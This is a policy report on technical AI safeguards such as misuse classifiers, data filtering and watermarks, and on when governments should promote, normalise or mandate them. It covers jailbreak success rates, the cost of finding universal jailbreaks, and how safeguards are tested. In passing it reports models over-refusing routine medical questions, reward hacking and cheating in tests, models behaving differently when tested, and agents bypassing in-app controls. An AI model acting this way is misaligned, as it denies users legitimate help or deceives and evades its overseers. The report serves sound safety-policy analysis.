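# Technical AI safeguards: when to promote them, make them normal practice, or require them by law

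## What technical safeguards are, and the steps from encouragement to law

A technical safeguard is a measure built into an AI model, or into the system around it, that prevents or limits harm. Examples include software that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a dangerous virus and an invisible mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated. AI companies have mostly introduced such measures by choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. For each safeguard, governments can help companies adopt it, make it expected practice, or require it by law.

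The safeguards in this report apply mostly to general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer unaided. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, a term that several laws define by the computing power used in training.

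### Where safeguards act

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards by when they act. Some act during training. For example, a developer can remove virology papers from a model's training text so that the model is less able to help someone make a biological weapon. Because this protection is in the weights, it stays with every copy of the model, which makes the method especially attractive for open-weight models. Filtering seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour, and filtering such large datasets is expensive and prone to error.

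Other safeguards act around a model already in use. A misuse classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks those that would help someone do serious harm. A company that serves a model from its own machines can run a classifier on every conversation, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave it out.

Watermarks are among the safeguards that work after a model's output has left the company. An image generator adds a faint pattern to the pixels, which software can detect but people cannot see. The pattern helps a newspaper or social media platform recognise a fake photograph later, provided nobody has edited the pattern away, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one. All of these safeguards fail some of the time, so developers increasingly combine several.

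A safeguard can be separated from the abilities it guards, so a company can release the same model with more or less protection. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, did this in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two are the same model, but Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Earlier that year, Anthropic had given only a handful of organisations access to a model of this class because it considered no existing safeguard sufficient for a public release. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards in place.

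### Safeguards and the checks on them

Tests, audits and company policies often appear in the same documents as safeguards, but they do a different job. A test measures something but protects nobody by itself. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor help in biology that they could find nowhere else, so the company added a broad biology classifier. An audit is an examination, usually by an outsider, of whether a company's controls work as the company claims. A policy sets out what the company intends to do. The most important kind of policy in this field is the safety framework, a developer's published plan that states which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it applies at each level of danger. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks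 in 2025.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, separates safeguards from checks fairly well. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers. The safeguards are in the first, where the companies promise controls against cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and against models that break into other systems. The other three are checks: an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

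The distinction matters in law because a government can require the checks without requiring any safeguard. American states have so far done roughly this. The laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to publish a plan but does not require any particular safeguard, such as a filter. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and that government bodies have powers to verify their claims.

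### Promote, normalise, mandate

Promoting a safeguard means making it easier or more attractive to adopt, through funding, free tools, guidance or testing, without requiring anyone to adopt it. Normalising a safeguard means making it expected practice, through pledges, standards, purchasing terms or public comparison, so that a developer without it must explain why. Mandating a safeguard means legally requiring developers to have it, or to reach a certain level of protection, with a penalty if they fail.

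An early official version of this sequence appeared in a 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the American government's telecommunications policy agency. The agency headed one recommendation "Encourage, Standardize, and, if Appropriate, Compel Auditing and Transparency for Foundation Models". (A foundation model here means a general-purpose model.) It applied the sequence to audits and transparency, not to safeguards. It wanted the government to standardise testing methods and to encourage outside audits of certain closed models, or require them where it had the authority, because the abilities of the best closed models indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later. NTIA found too little evidence either to recommend restricting the release of weights or to rule it out, so any legal requirements would have applied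 first to supplying information.

To build a misuse classifier, a developer first writes a list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The developer then generates artificial examples of allowed and prohibited content and trains the classifier on them. When the classifier flags a request, the system can refuse to answer or, as Fable 5 does in biology, pass the request to an older model that would be less useful to an attacker.

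Promoting the classifier is largely a matter of reducing the computing it needs and the number of harmless requests it refuses. Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a design that needs much less computing. A simple detector, which reuses calculations the main model has already made, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The extra computing fell to about 1%, and false refusals to 0.05% in a month of real traffic. Other developers can study the method in Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), or they can use a ready-made classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight one that works in many languages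 and covers forbidden subjects from chemical weapons and malware to fraud. A small company without a safety team could put such a tool in front of its own model. Governments can also provide funding. NTIA recommended research grants and subsidised computing for outside research, and named measures against the risks of open-weight models as a priority.

Misuse classifiers are also partway to becoming normal practice. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a classifier for biology topics too, according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The signatories of the White House accord have publicly promised controls on biological and chemical threats, which a classifier is an obvious way to provide, and will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord brought no new regulatory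 requirements and left the companies to police themselves. The pressure on each company to comply comes from comparison with its rivals. Once several of them run a classifier, customers and journalists can ask the remaining one why it does not, and a government can decline to buy from it.

A mandate would turn that awkward question into a legal liability. The three state laws do not require a misuse classifier, and Congress has passed no federal AI law. A future statute could require the classifier by name, or it could require a result and let developers choose how to achieve it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft close to the second approach, first reported by Politico. The bill would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than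 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A company whose model could help someone build a biological weapon would presumably need a classifier, or something equally effective, to avoid such an order.

These steps can overlap, as they now do in the United States, where a company can sign a voluntary federal pledge and also be required to report incidents to California. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, while California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

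Voluntary commitments may also take a long time to become law. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that when leading AI companies made such commitments at the White House in July 2023, the Biden administration said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. More than three years later, that legislation does not exist, and the 2026 accord similarly states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

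Governments can also skip steps. In June 2026, with no federal AI statute in place, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. A legislature that goes straight to a mandate may require something nobody can yet supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for this reason, describing it as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" that reads like a list of obligations. The framework's requirements for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on groundwork that hasn't been laid out.

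Legal requirements can also be reversed. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would replace them with federal duties. If Congress overrode the state laws and enacted weaker duties, or none, legal requirements would become voluntary practice again.

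### The argument over mandates

Whether any safeguard should be required by law is disputed, partly because it is hard to decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The argument for eventual mandates begins with the fact that a safeguard burdens a developer and its customers but mostly protects people who may never have used the product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A competitor that skips the precaution can sell a model that answers more questions and costs less to run, and it would bear only a fraction of the damage if its model helped start an epidemic. Ordinary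 customers then have a reason to prefer the less careful company. So do people who mean harm, and if they move to providers without the safeguard (displacement), the careful company can lose business without making the public much safer. On this view, pledges are a weak remedy because the company with the most to gain from breaking one is the company whose conduct matters most. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives are not well aligned with thorough risk management, and consider it likely that companies will differ in how well they keep voluntary commitments. A law would put the same burden on every competitor it covers, which may be part of why a developer such as Anthropic asks for one.

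Opponents of early mandates worry that the law would lock in early designs and put newcomers at a disadvantage. If a legislature had copied the best classifier of 2025 into a statute, it would have required a design that added almost a quarter to computing costs and that its own inventor replaced about a year later. Fable 5's biology classifier changed even faster. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found the model refusing routine cases of inherited metabolic disease and standard anatomy and physiology questions for medical students, although the researchers could not tell from outside whether the classifier was responsible. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules within two months of the launch, and in the company's testing the number of biology requests diverted to the older model fell by about 85%. A law based on the early version might have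 kept it in use after better ones existed. Newcomers could be at a disadvantage because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and testing over more revenue, and is more likely to be involved when officials settle the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the biggest AI companies agreed at the White House in August 2026 to a voluntary framework for government review of new models, that the public could not see the text, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the framework. One answer is to exempt small companies, as the framework behind Anthropic's bill does. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only companies that trained very large models and also had annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

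## Establishing that a safeguard works

Both sides of the argument over mandates need to know whether a given safeguard works, which is hard to establish. Four measures cover most of the question. The first is the share of harmful attempts the safeguard stops, which measures its current protection. The second is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake. The third is overhead, the extra computing, delay and staff time it requires for as long as it is on. The fourth is durability, how long the protection lasts as attackers find new methods and models improve.

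### Four measures of quality

The share of attempts a safeguard stops depends heavily on who chooses the attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of jailbreaks for hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.) That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't mean that 91.5% of real attackers would fail, because they choose their own methods and change them after a refusal. An answer that breaks the rules may also be useless to the person who asked for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which sums up two years of government testing, measures whether a model complies with a forbidden request. The institute cautions that this doesn't capture whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use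 it.

A filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful request, so developers should report the false refusal rate along with the share of harmful requests stopped. They can always improve one by letting the other get worse. Small error rates also matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter stops 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so about five of every six blocked requests are harmless. An average over all users can also hide a much higher false refusal rate among biologists or security engineers, whose ordinary questions look most like an attacker's. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers both measures in outline. The company found that the model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

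Running costs can fall quickly, as they did with Anthropic's second classifier design, but finding a safeguard's weaknesses can also be expensive. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. That is about 80 years of work for one chip of the kind OpenAI used as its unit. A small developer may be able to afford a ready-made classifier but not this kind of search.

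Durability is the easiest measure to neglect because a test on release day cannot show it. OpenAI planned to keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people reported. For open-weight models, durability also means surviving deliberate retraining, and the results depend on the kind of model. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, found that language models whose training text had been filtered to contain little about biological threats resisted far more retraining than models with earlier protections. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, harmful knowledge may survive filtering and common techniques can recover it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* called filtering in protein models "effective and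 selective, but not necessarily durable" against further training. A good result for one type of model is therefore weak evidence about another.

Some safeguards weaken because models advance. For example, reading a model's written reasoning reveals less once the model can do hard tasks while writing down fewer steps. Lawmakers should therefore treat any finding that a safeguard works as temporary, and let it lapse unless new tests on current models confirm it.

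### Why stopping 99% of attempts may not be enough

Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful attempts and an attacker tries a thousand times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The attacker is almost certain to get through at least once, and on average will get through ten times. Even 69 attempts give the attacker about a 50% chance of getting through at least once.

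If a filter lets through a share *p* of attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three filters.

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

To hold a thousand-attempt attacker to a 1% chance, the filter can let through only about one attempt in 100,000.

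Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the developer or the attacker. Someone who repeats the same request to a filter that always reaches the same decision gains nothing, while a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and succeeds more often than the formula predicts. The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the chance of success against the 99% filter falls to about 18%, although an attacker with fifty accounts still gets a thousand attempts. The same filter can therefore protect well at one company and poorly at another that doesn't check who its users are.

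Large trials also show that a system can resist a high percentage of attacks and still be unsafe. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. The models resisted over 96% of them, but more than 62,000 succeeded. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described a chatbot that refused to help with a biological weapon. The institute's staff then used software to send it thousands of questions until it answered.

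For this reason, testers increasingly measure how much time or money it takes to defeat a safeguard. The AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost in money. It reports that none of FAR.AI's attacks defeated Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the organisation found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models varied more than a hundredfold. Such figures are more useful to officials than percentages because they suggest which attackers a safeguard will keep out, but they go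 out of date too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attack that took an expert a working day in 2025 may need much less human effort now.

### What testing has found so far

Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards were useful and improving, but not reliable. Filters on requests and answers are very effective against accidental harm and reduce misuse. Developers reported a fall in how often attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads succeeded within ten attempts, but the rate was still relatively high for models released up to August 2025. Users could sometimes get forbidden help by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, and some chatbots were more likely to behave harmfully in languages rare in their training data.

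Almost every leading developer trains its models to refuse attacks by using examples of them. But developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. Mathematical proof that a model is safe would avoid this problem, but researchers cannot yet produce such proofs for large models. The proofs also assume that the model will face the same conditions in use as in testing.

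Combining safeguards helps most when they fail on different inputs. Two filters that each miss 1% of attempts for unrelated reasons will together miss about one in 10,000. If both were trained on the same examples, they may miss the same attempts, in which case the second adds little.

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. The progress it recorded was mostly in safeguards against biological misuse and at companies that had added several layers of protection. It was often much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful request, even from the same model. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the company had put into them. A government therefore can't assume that safeguards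 will improve as models become more capable.

A safeguard that experts can defeat may still be worth having. The institute argues that strong protection on the most capable models delays the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which governments can prepare and defenders can use the same ability first. On this view, a biology safeguard could succeed by stopping novices for two years, even if specialists got through. Whether that is enough depends on how many people want to cause the harm, how skilled they are, and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

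Evidence from real use is much thinner than evidence from tests. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use general-purpose AI, and wide variation in how much developers disclose. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Company logs provide only part of the missing evidence, because they record the requests that a filter blocked but not the harmful ones that nobody noticed. Without an estimate of the harmful requests that were missed, it is impossible to tell how much harm a safeguard has prevented.

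Independent testing also depends on companies and governments allowing it. The British institute gets early access to models under voluntary agreements. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, there were reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is.

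### The 2024 expert survey

With so little evidence from real use, policymakers have also turned to expert opinion. The largest such exercise for general-purpose AI took place while the European Union was preparing guidance for its AI Act. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. About 41% worked in academia and 40% in non-profit organisations, but only 8% in industry. They rated how much each of 27 practices would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harmful bias.

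The most popular practices were checks on developers. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For risk assessments and outside audits before release, the ranges were 70% to 86% and 62% to 87%. Filtering requests and answers was the only technical safeguard among the eight practices that the researchers singled out as priorities. Between 51% and 84% of the experts thought it effective, and 98% thought it feasible.

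At least 91% of the experts considered every one of the 27 practices technically feasible, but the survey didn't measure whether any safeguard works. The list included training a model to "unlearn" specific dangerous abilities, and more than a year later Bengio and colleagues still described the available methods as fragile and liable to damage other abilities. A company can attempt a practice long before it can do it dependably. The survey also assumed that the law would require each practice, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, which are the points on which a legislator most needs evidence. The survey is best read as a record of where informed people in 2024 expected protection to come from.

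### How to test a safeguard

The most useful official guidance on testing is the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), which sets out five steps for protections against misuse. A developer starts by stating what the safeguard must achieve. "The safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model" is a requirement that testers can check, whereas "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" is a rule for users and gives them nothing to test the safeguard against. The institute suggests also stating which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them, since a safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a trained chemist.

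The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, as a misuse classifier does. Others keep dangerous people from getting access, for example by closing accounts. A third group keeps the other safeguards working, for instance by monitoring for new jailbreaks. Next, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards together meet the requirement. It can have specialists attack the system, run automated attacks, and check the safeguards against fixed sets of requests. The institute wants outsiders either to collect some of this evidence or to review it. The developer then plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear after release. Finally, it writes down why the evidence and the retesting plan are sufficient, shares this reasoning with outside reviewers, and may publish a version without the sensitive details.

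That last step is the hardest, because a test may show that an expert needed seven hours to defeat a safeguard, but someone still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) addresses this with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. For a biology classifier, the argument might start with the hours an expert needed, use them to estimate how many less skilled people could also defeat it, and then estimate the likely increase in attacks. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer see which step is weakest, which will often be the estimate of how many people would try.

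### False security

A weak test can do more damage when it is written into law. Once a government certifies that a safeguard has passed, customers and officials may stop asking how good it is, and the company has less reason to improve it. The certificate does not stop attackers, but it may lead the public to accept the release of a more dangerous model in the belief that they are protected.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the British institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every harmful hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so a certificate based on that test would have described safeguards no longer in use. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

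Legislators also have to decide whether to publish the test. If companies know what it contains, they can train their models to pass it without making them much safer. If the test is secret, a company that fails can't easily challenge the result, and the public can't judge whether the test was any good. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to techUK (2024), a trade association, and does not intend its results as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". Raconteur adds that the tests can't certify a model because they are not standardised. Standards are only now being developed. The international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute (2026).

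*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) points out that watermarking appeared in policy documents from the European Union, the White House and the G7 while it was unclear whether existing methods could achieve policymakers' aims or would keep up with better AI. The paper also warns against relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly social; a watermark, for example, cannot make viewers care whether a video is fake.

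Laws can still require tests. A government can require a company to publish how long its safeguards withstood attack, and who attacked them, without declaring the model safe. The danger comes from setting a pass mark that implies more than the test measured.

### When a safeguard is mature enough

The checklist below is this report's own synthesis, not one issued by a regulator or standards body. It covers only whether a safeguard is ready. A safeguard can work very well against a harm that doesn't call for a law, so whether to mandate it is a separate question.

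The standard for promotion is low because funding and free tools can produce the missing evidence, and little is lost if the safeguard doesn't work. The standard for a legal requirement is much higher because a company can't opt out of a bad rule. A safeguard should meet every line in a column before a government takes the step that column covers. The table has no numerical pass marks because they depend on the harm. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert effort to break might be plenty of protection against help with petty fraud but far too little against help with a pandemic virus.

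| What to check | Mature enough to promote | Mature enough to normalise | Mature enough to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone can explain which harm it reduces and how | Developers state the harm and the attackers in a form that a test can check | A regulator can tell from evidence whether a developer has met the requirement |
| Harmful attempts stopped | It does better than no safeguard in the developer's own tests | Outside testers confirm the result, including against people who keep trying | Several independent teams get similar results on different developers' models |
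| False refusals | The developer measures them | The developer publishes them alongside the share of attempts stopped | The rate is known and tolerable for the professions it affects most, and people blocked by mistake have a remedy |
| Running cost | At least one developer knows it | A mid-sized developer can afford it | The smallest company under the rule can afford it, including the testing |
| Durability | Its known weaknesses are public | Developers retest it after release and with each new model | Approval expires without fresh tests, and a better method can replace it |
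| Evidence from real use | None needed yet | Some developers use it and report failures as well as successes | More than one developer has used it long enough to show how it holds up outside tests |
| Quality of the test | An informal test will do | Developers and outside testers share a common method | A regulator or auditor can repeat the test on the version that the public uses |

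## Promoting and normalising a safeguard without a law

Governments, customers and rival companies can all push a developer towards a safeguard without a law. Their methods differ mainly in the consequences of refusing. A company can ignore a free tool without consequence, while one that breaks a signed promise may have to explain itself in public.

### Lowering the cost of adoption

Funding research puts the least pressure on developers. A government pays a university or company to invent a safeguard or make an existing one cheaper, and developers get the method without paying to develop it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, steers some federal grants towards companies that build AI for finding software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Grants help most when nobody yet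 knows how to build a good safeguard. They help much less when developers know the method but leave it out because it uses computing power and annoys customers, since a research grant compensates them for neither.

Free tools also save a developer the work of building a safeguard from a research paper. On 1 December 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released Model Risk Bench as a free download. It combines shared definitions of risk, tests, and extra training aimed at the weaknesses the tests find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia also gives away OpenShell, which limits what an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) can do and records its actions. Nvidia designed a companion system, Sentry, that runs on a separate chip and can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross those limits. The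 company put the limits outside the model because, in recent incidents, agents had bypassed controls inside the application. Sentry needs Nvidia hardware, so the free software may also help sell chips. The larger weakness is that a tool protects only the systems of people who install it, and someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it will not install one.

In government testing, the developer hands over a model, usually before release, and officials supply skilled attackers. The developer gets a list of faults its own staff missed, in time to fix them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in the United States in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.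 Testers can also notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on how often models cheated in its tests, either by going outside the permitted scope or by doing something the rules forbade. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the software that checked the full record of each run may have missed some cheating.

Government testers can examine only what companies submit, and the public may never see the results. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. A private report still helps the developer, but customers can't use it to choose between products. Companies have occasionally published test results themselves, as in summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each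 ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and released the findings.

Guidance costs even less than testing, because one document can serve a whole industry. A leading American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework helps organisations identify, assess and reduce risks. It gives a company that wants to act responsibly a procedure to follow, and the company's lawyers can cite it if something goes wrong. However, nobody checks whether the company followed the procedure, and guidance that has to suit a bank, a hospital and a chatbot company can't be very specific about any one safeguard.

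### Pressure from buyers and insurers

Government departments and large companies can require certain safeguards in their purchasing contracts, so that a developer without them loses the sale. If the developer would rather maintain one version of its product than two, its other customers get the same safeguards.

The Pentagon has shown how much power a government has as a buyer, though it wasn't using that power to promote a safeguard. In early 2026, during a conflict with Anthropic, it labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic had sued and that the case was unresolved. A government that can exclude a supplier for lacking a safeguard can also exclude it for other reasons, so purchasing terms need published criteria. These terms also affect only companies that want the contract, and buyers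 mostly use them to protect themselves. A bank has good reason to insist that hidden instructions in an email can't take over its AI assistant, but less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make nerve gas.

Insurance encourages safeguards through price. An insurer that covers a company's AI accidents has a reason to ask about safeguards and charge less when it finds good ones, so a developer that lacks them pays a higher annual premium. This works well for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a chatbot's wrong advice, because insurers can learn from past claims. It works badly for catastrophes such as an AI-assisted epidemic, because there are no past claims to learn from and the damage could exceed everything the developer and its insurer own. A company that would go bankrupt anyway also gains little by insuring the part of the loss it could never pay. Insurance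 depends on liability too, because a developer has nothing to insure if no court would hold it responsible.

### Public comparison

An outside organisation can rank AI developers without their cooperation by running the same tests on their models and publishing the results. A developer with a poor score then has to explain itself to customers, journalists and its own staff.

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares how well AI models resist misuse across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and attacked each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. They found 448 universal jailbreaks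 for Grok 4.5, the cheapest of which cost about $58 to find, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cheapest of which cost about $278. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Every weakness belonged to a known type of attack that other companies already defended against. More research money would therefore have done little for the two weaker models, because their developers could have used existing methods.

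Such gaps make it easy for attackers to switch models. If Claude refuses a request, they can try Grok. FAR.AI published the ranking with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists known attacks that any leading model should withstand, but no company has to meet it.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Its 17 sets of tests cover subjects from manipulative design to data protection and bias. The most widely reported set measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan argues that the target should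 be very close to 0%, because agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. At a thousand chances a day, the best model would cheat about eight times and the worst more than six hundred times.

These rates measure conduct, so they can't show which safeguard, if any, produced a good result. A low rate might come from better training, a monitor around the model or a habit the developer never deliberately taught. The order of the models also changes from test to test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant to hidden instructions, and attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. The least resistant were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64.7%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher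 Scores*. A buyer who chose Google because of this test might still get a model that cheats in most runs. The tracker is therefore good evidence that voluntary protection is uneven, but weak evidence for requiring any particular safeguard.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings. It built 12 of the tests with Nvidia, but one of Nvidia's models came last on hidden instructions, which is some reassurance of Gray Swan's independence. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the results will start a "race to the top". Companies that sell to cautious businesses have a reason to join, but a developer whose customers prefer an AI that refuses nothing may not.

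### Industry standards

An industry standard goes further than a ranking because companies agree on a shared method. The clearest success so far is in marking AI-generated media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity maintains a standard for attaching a record of origin to a picture or recording. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 promises to the White House and found that the eight that made image or audio models averaged 83.9% on marking content, although Apple, which had such models, scored zero. Six of the eight sat on the coalition's steering committee.

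Companies have an unusually strong reason to cooperate on records of origin, because a record is of little use unless other companies' software can read it. Most safeguards give them no such reason. A misuse classifier, for example, works just as well if no other company has one. An industry body also tends to write rules that its members can already meet, and it has little influence over a developer that never joins.

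### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

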